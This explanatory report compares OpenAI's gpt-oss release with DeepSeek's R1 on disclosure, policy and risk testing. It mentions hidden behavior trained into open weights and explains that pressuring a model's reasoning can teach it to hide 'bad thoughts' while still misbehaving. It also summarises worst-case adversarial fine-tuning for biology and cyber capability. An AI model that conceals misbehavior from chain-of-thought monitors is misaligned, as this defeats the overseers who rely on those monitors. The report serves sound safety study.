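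Vice had little sympathy for OpenAI's complaint because the company had brushed aside lawsuits over its own training on newspapers and books. OpenAI could answer that its customers agree to its terms of service, while it had no such contract with most authors. Still, six weeks later it asked the US government to protect AI companies' ability to learn from copyrighted material.

### The submission to the White House

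Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made that request on 13 March in the company's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He wrote that R1 was noteworthy mainly as a measure of the competition with China. He described its reasoning as "at best on par with several US models", but said the model showed that America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing".

He described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data on demand. He also wrote that its models were more willing to explain crimes such as identity fraud.

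Lehane gave no source for the claims of state subsidy and control. A private hedge fund owns DeepSeek, and a duty to obey Chinese law is a weaker tie than state control. His privacy warning also blurs the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to DeepSeek, and the open weights, which people can run on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. The risk of manipulation is harder to dismiss, because a developer could train hidden behavior into a model before releasing it, and publishing the weights does not make such behavior easy to find.

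Lehane proposed sorting countries into three tiers, with America's allies and other countries committed to democratic principles for AI at the top. For data centers in those countries, he suggested security rules that could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". He had just accused DeepSeek of both, though he did not name it in that clause. OpenAI was thus prepared to restrict Chinese models in some places, whereas Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

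Lehane called the choice between open and closed source "a false choice" because America needed both, and argued that making open models readily available to developers in friendly countries would strengthen America's advantage. He thought any controls on weights should take account of the need to spread American models instead of Chinese ones. Six weeks after Altman spoke of being on the wrong side of history, OpenAI was presenting open models as a way to compete with China.

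### A change of mind or a reply to competition

Some evidence suggests that Altman meant what he wrote on Reddit. If he had only wanted to calm critics, he probably would not have volunteered that OpenAI's staff disagreed or that open source was not a priority. He also criticized OpenAI's past conduct, when he could have just announced that it was considering an open model. OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

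Competition explains the timing better. Altman made the admission eleven days after R1 came out, the same week DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Competition also explains which kinds of openness OpenAI chose. It lengthened o3-mini's reasoning summaries, which made the model more attractive to customers who had seen R1's full reasoning, but it kept the raw text hidden, which would have been most useful to rivals. Lehane based his case for open models on American influence abroad.

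The two explanations overlap, since people can sincerely change their minds because a competitor has proved them wrong, which is what "Credit to r1 for updating us" describes. But if Altman had come to believe that secrecy in general was a mistake, publishing o1's training method would have been an obvious first step. DeepSeek had just shown how to train a comparable model, so OpenAI had much less to lose by explaining its own approach. Neither Altman nor Weil offered to do so when a user asked them about publishing research.

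## What OpenAI released with gpt-oss, compared with DeepSeek's R1

### From the announcement to the release

OpenAI released gpt-oss about six months after Altman's remark about open source. In February 2025 he suggested that the company might release either an o3-mini-level model or one for mobile devices. In a poll on X, 53.9% of respondents preferred the o3-mini-level model, DIGITIMES reported. OpenAI was more definite at the end of March, when its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said it planned to release "a very capable open language model in the coming months" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

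Lightcap gave customer demand as the reason. Start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek looked like the direct cause of the turnaround, but industry insiders told the magazine that demand from businesses had probably mattered too.

In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely because of security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The company wanted to run more safety tests in high-risk areas, and Altman noted that nobody can take weights back after a release. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, its closed flagship model.

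### The two models

Both gpt-oss models use a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does. The larger has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as R1's MIT licence, and added a usage policy.

The gpt-oss models are much easier to run than R1. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each instead of the common 16, so gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 GB, which many laptops have. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 GB even at 8 bits each, more than eight 80 GB chips can hold.

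OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed reasoning models, and that gpt-oss-20b performed about as well as o3-mini. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest on which R1 had scored 79.8%, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.8% and gpt-oss-20b scored 92.1%, both at their highest reasoning setting. The smaller model therefore beat the January version of R1 there with about 1/32 as many weights.

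The gpt-oss models were weaker at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, compared with 23.4% and 75.0% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed this to the models' size, since smaller models store less knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) noted that the models also handled only text, unlike most of OpenAI's recent models.

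Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI declined to benchmark the gpt-oss models against Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's and left that to outsiders. OpenAI did compare them with Chinese models on biological risk.

### What each company disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is the main source for what the company disclosed. The R1 column below includes what DeepSeek added in September 2025.

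| | DeepSeek's R1 | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models | Two models |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |
| Architecture | Mixture of experts; 37 billion of 671 billion weights per token | Mixture of experts; 5.1 of 117 billion and 3.6 of 21 billion weights per token |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model, sources not listed; reinforcement-learning questions counted by type, with samples | "Trillions of tokens" of mostly English text, sources not listed |
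| Reinforcement learning algorithm | GRPO, with scoring rules and settings | Not named; "similar" to that of closed models |
| Compute or cost | 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3 and 147,000 for R1, priced at $2 an hour | 2.1 million GPU-hours for the larger model, almost ten times fewer for the smaller; no price |
| Failed experiments | Two methods, with reasons | None |
| Chain of thought | Full text; training rewarded use of a single language | Full text; no direct training on its content |
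| Safety testing | Safety and jailbreak tests, published in September | Tests of the released model and of maliciously retrained versions, published at release |

The companies differ least in what they disclosed about architecture. Nobody can run a model without knowing its structure, so a developer that releases weights has little choice but to disclose it. OpenAI's model card specifies a standard linear router, the part of the network that picks experts for each token. It picks 4 of 128 experts in the larger model and 4 of 32 in the smaller. Goldman was therefore mistaken when he criticized OpenAI for not describing the router and wrote that the model used 12 of 64 experts.

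OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million GPU-hours is unusually specific for an American laboratory. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, that computing time would cost $4.2 million, less than V3's $5.576 million. Altman described the release as "the result of billions of dollars of research", but both figures can be right because the $4.2 million, like V3's figure, covers only one training run.

OpenAI disclosed much less about its training methods. It wrote that it post-trained the models much as it had o4-mini, by fine-tuning them on examples and then using reinforcement learning with a lot of computing power. The model card instead compares the reinforcement learning with o3's. OpenAI had not published a recipe for o3 or o4-mini, so neither comparison helps outsiders much. According to the card, the training problems came from coding, mathematics, science and other fields, and the models learned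 to use a web browser and run Python code. The card does not explain how OpenAI scored the answers or how many problems it used.

OpenAI released the tools developers need to run the models, including its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the software for its chat format and sample code for several kinds of hardware. It also explained how to choose between three levels of reasoning effort. Developers could use all of this to build a product on gpt-oss, but not to train a similar model. The R1 paper, by contrast, gave other laboratories a method they could try on their own models.

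### The chain of thought

Releasing the weights exposed the chain of thought, but OpenAI could still decide how to train it. OpenAI put no direct pressure on the content of either gpt-oss model's reasoning, because such pressure can teach a model to hide "bad thoughts" and still misbehave. OpenAI had raised this concern with o1, and its researchers later confirmed it. The company hoped developers would use the models' reasoning to build systems that monitor for misbehavior.

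In an example from the announcement, a developer's instruction tells gpt-oss-120b not to say the word "5" in any form and to use a decimal between 4 and 5 if it must. When a user asks it to count to five, the model mentions the forbidden number repeatedly in its reasoning but follows the rule in its answer, ending the count with "about 4.9". The reasoning can also contain false or harmful statements, so OpenAI advised developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarizing it.

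gpt-oss has an advantage over R1 for research on monitoring, because DeepSeek shaped R1's reasoning by rewarding it for staying in one language. DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, which it trained without that reward, so the advantage over DeepSeek's release as a whole is smaller.

The release also qualifies OpenAI's argument that it had to hide reasoning to prevent distillation. The Apache licence doesn't forbid training other models on gpt-oss's output, so rivals could legally collect chains of thought from a model close to o4-mini in performance. OpenAI evidently found that acceptable for a model it was about to surpass with GPT-5.

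### Testing for malicious use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold for capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. The released version of gpt-oss-120b was below that threshold in all three. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model, so a test of the released version is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

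Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore retrained the model as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data, good training software and a large computing budget. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and data from experts, and another in cybersecurity, using contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software. The training used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which few attackers could match.

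Neither version reached "High", according to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. The biology version did worse overall than o3, which was also below that threshold. The cybersecurity version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level contests. No model OpenAI tested could complete an attack on any of its five simulated networks, even with hints.

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models more dangerous. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the retrained model generally did better on biological tasks than an updated R1 from May 2025. Then two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI found they were about level with the retrained gpt-oss. It concluded that its release would add little to the danger. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI had retrained its own model but not the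 Chinese ones.

If every developer compares its model with the best open one available, though, a series of releases can add a lot of risk even when each adds little. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a better safeguard against this than the comparison, because it doesn't change when a rival releases a stronger model.

SecureBio also reviewed the retraining method, along with METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the data, and had a one-hour session with the people who had designed the test. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data and a new biology test. It rejected a request to rerun every test with more elaborate software around the model because it expected little gain.

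The review was serious, but OpenAI's own group made the final judgment. The result also depends on the methods of August 2025, while the weights will remain available indefinitely. OpenAI warned that its scores on the cybersecurity contests were probably lower bounds, since better software or training could improve them.

DeepSeek published no comparable test with R1. The safety evaluation it added in September measured how R1 responded to harmful requests and jailbreaks, not how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Nature*'s referees examined DeepSeek's work well after people had downloaded the weights, whereas OpenAI heard from its reviewers before releasing anything. OpenAI was therefore more transparent than DeepSeek about the risks of release. This helps the public judge a release and gives other developers a testing method to copy, but it doesn't help them understand how OpenAI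 trained the model.

### OpenAI's motives and its critics

OpenAI presented the release both as a service to customers and as a way to extend American influence. It wrote that access to capable open models from the United States "helps expand democratic AI rails", and Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an American system "based on democratic values". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the models complementary to its other products. In the announcement, OpenAI directed developers who need images, audio or closer integration to its paid service.

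Altman was more direct a few days later. NDTV quoted him as saying that without such a release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models", and that this had "loomed large" in the decision, though it was not the only factor. He named DeepSeek and Kimi K2. *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025) reports that he made some of his comments on China at a dinner with reporters on 14 August and that others were published soon after. In the same comments, Altman doubted that export controls work. He and Amodei drew nearly opposite lessons from Chinese progress. Amodei wanted to limit China's access to chips, while Altman wanted to offer the world an American alternative to China's models.

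Critics thought OpenAI had given away very little. Goldman wrote that the company was keeping its "crown jewels", including its training data and the methods behind its most advanced models. Before the release, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that OpenAI had used only publicly known components so it could release a useful model without leaking intellectual property.

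Patel's account fits the model card, which cites published papers for nearly every part of the architecture. It is also compatible with OpenAI's statement that it used its "most advanced" training techniques, because secret training methods can improve a model with a familiar architecture.

Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, defended OpenAI's release, telling Goldman that the company had to balance usefulness to the public against the risk to its business. He thought it had done as well as it could, giving start-ups and developers something valuable while protecting its core business. He added that Meta and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had also withheld proprietary information.

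Gordic defends the release well as a business decision but concedes the critics' main point, that the most valuable methods stayed secret. In July 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offered an explanation for why DeepSeek had been willing to publish its methods. She said that leading companies can charge for access to their models and have little reason to give them away, while followers can use open releases to show how advanced they are and to earn goodwill. In *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Gordon quoted this and suggested that the United States was now the follower on open models. OpenAI fits both parts of Toner's account, since it followed China in releasing weights but kept secret the methods that still gave it a lead in closed models.

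### Open weights after gpt-oss

OpenAI refused to commit to a schedule for further open models. On 29 October 2025 it released two more as a research preview (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). They are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content. A developer writes a safety policy, and the model reasons about whether a message complies with it. They are useful for moderation but not a new generation of general-purpose models.

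OpenAI does not seem to have released a new generation of open-weight models since gpt-oss. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no open-weight model. In August 2026, the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to show the speed of its new chip, in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

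OpenAI did support open weights politically, though slowly. On 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted about 25 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that OpenAI soon added its name. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Google.

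*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Microsoft published in full, argues that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but opposes "premature restrictions" and argues that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. Amodei disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

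The letter calls distillation widely used and legitimate, which fits poorly with OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this description surprising. But the letter also says the law should deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI could sign it without withdrawing its accusation.

OpenAI's signature on the letter is still a change from March 2025, when Lehane suggested that rules for data centers in allied countries might ban some models. The day before the letter appeared, Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though he avoided opposing a ban outright. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspected that business interests lay behind most of the support. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and OpenAI may have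 feared that a government able to ban Chinese models would also interfere with OpenAI's. The letter never mentions China. It calls for government investment in shared datasets and tools but not for companies to publish how they train their models, so OpenAI could sign it without promising to disclose anything.

American open-weight models have become more numerous but have not caught up with China's. In November 2025, The ATOM Project counted roughly 20 laboratories releasing good open models in each country, but many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licences. Investors had also become interested. The State of AI Report noted that Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion two months after gpt-oss came out.

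The most capable open-weight model is still Chinese. In December 2026 Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, trailed China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also Chinese, leads the open models on the cybersecurity index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These rankings do not measure which models people build on, which was Altman's stated concern.
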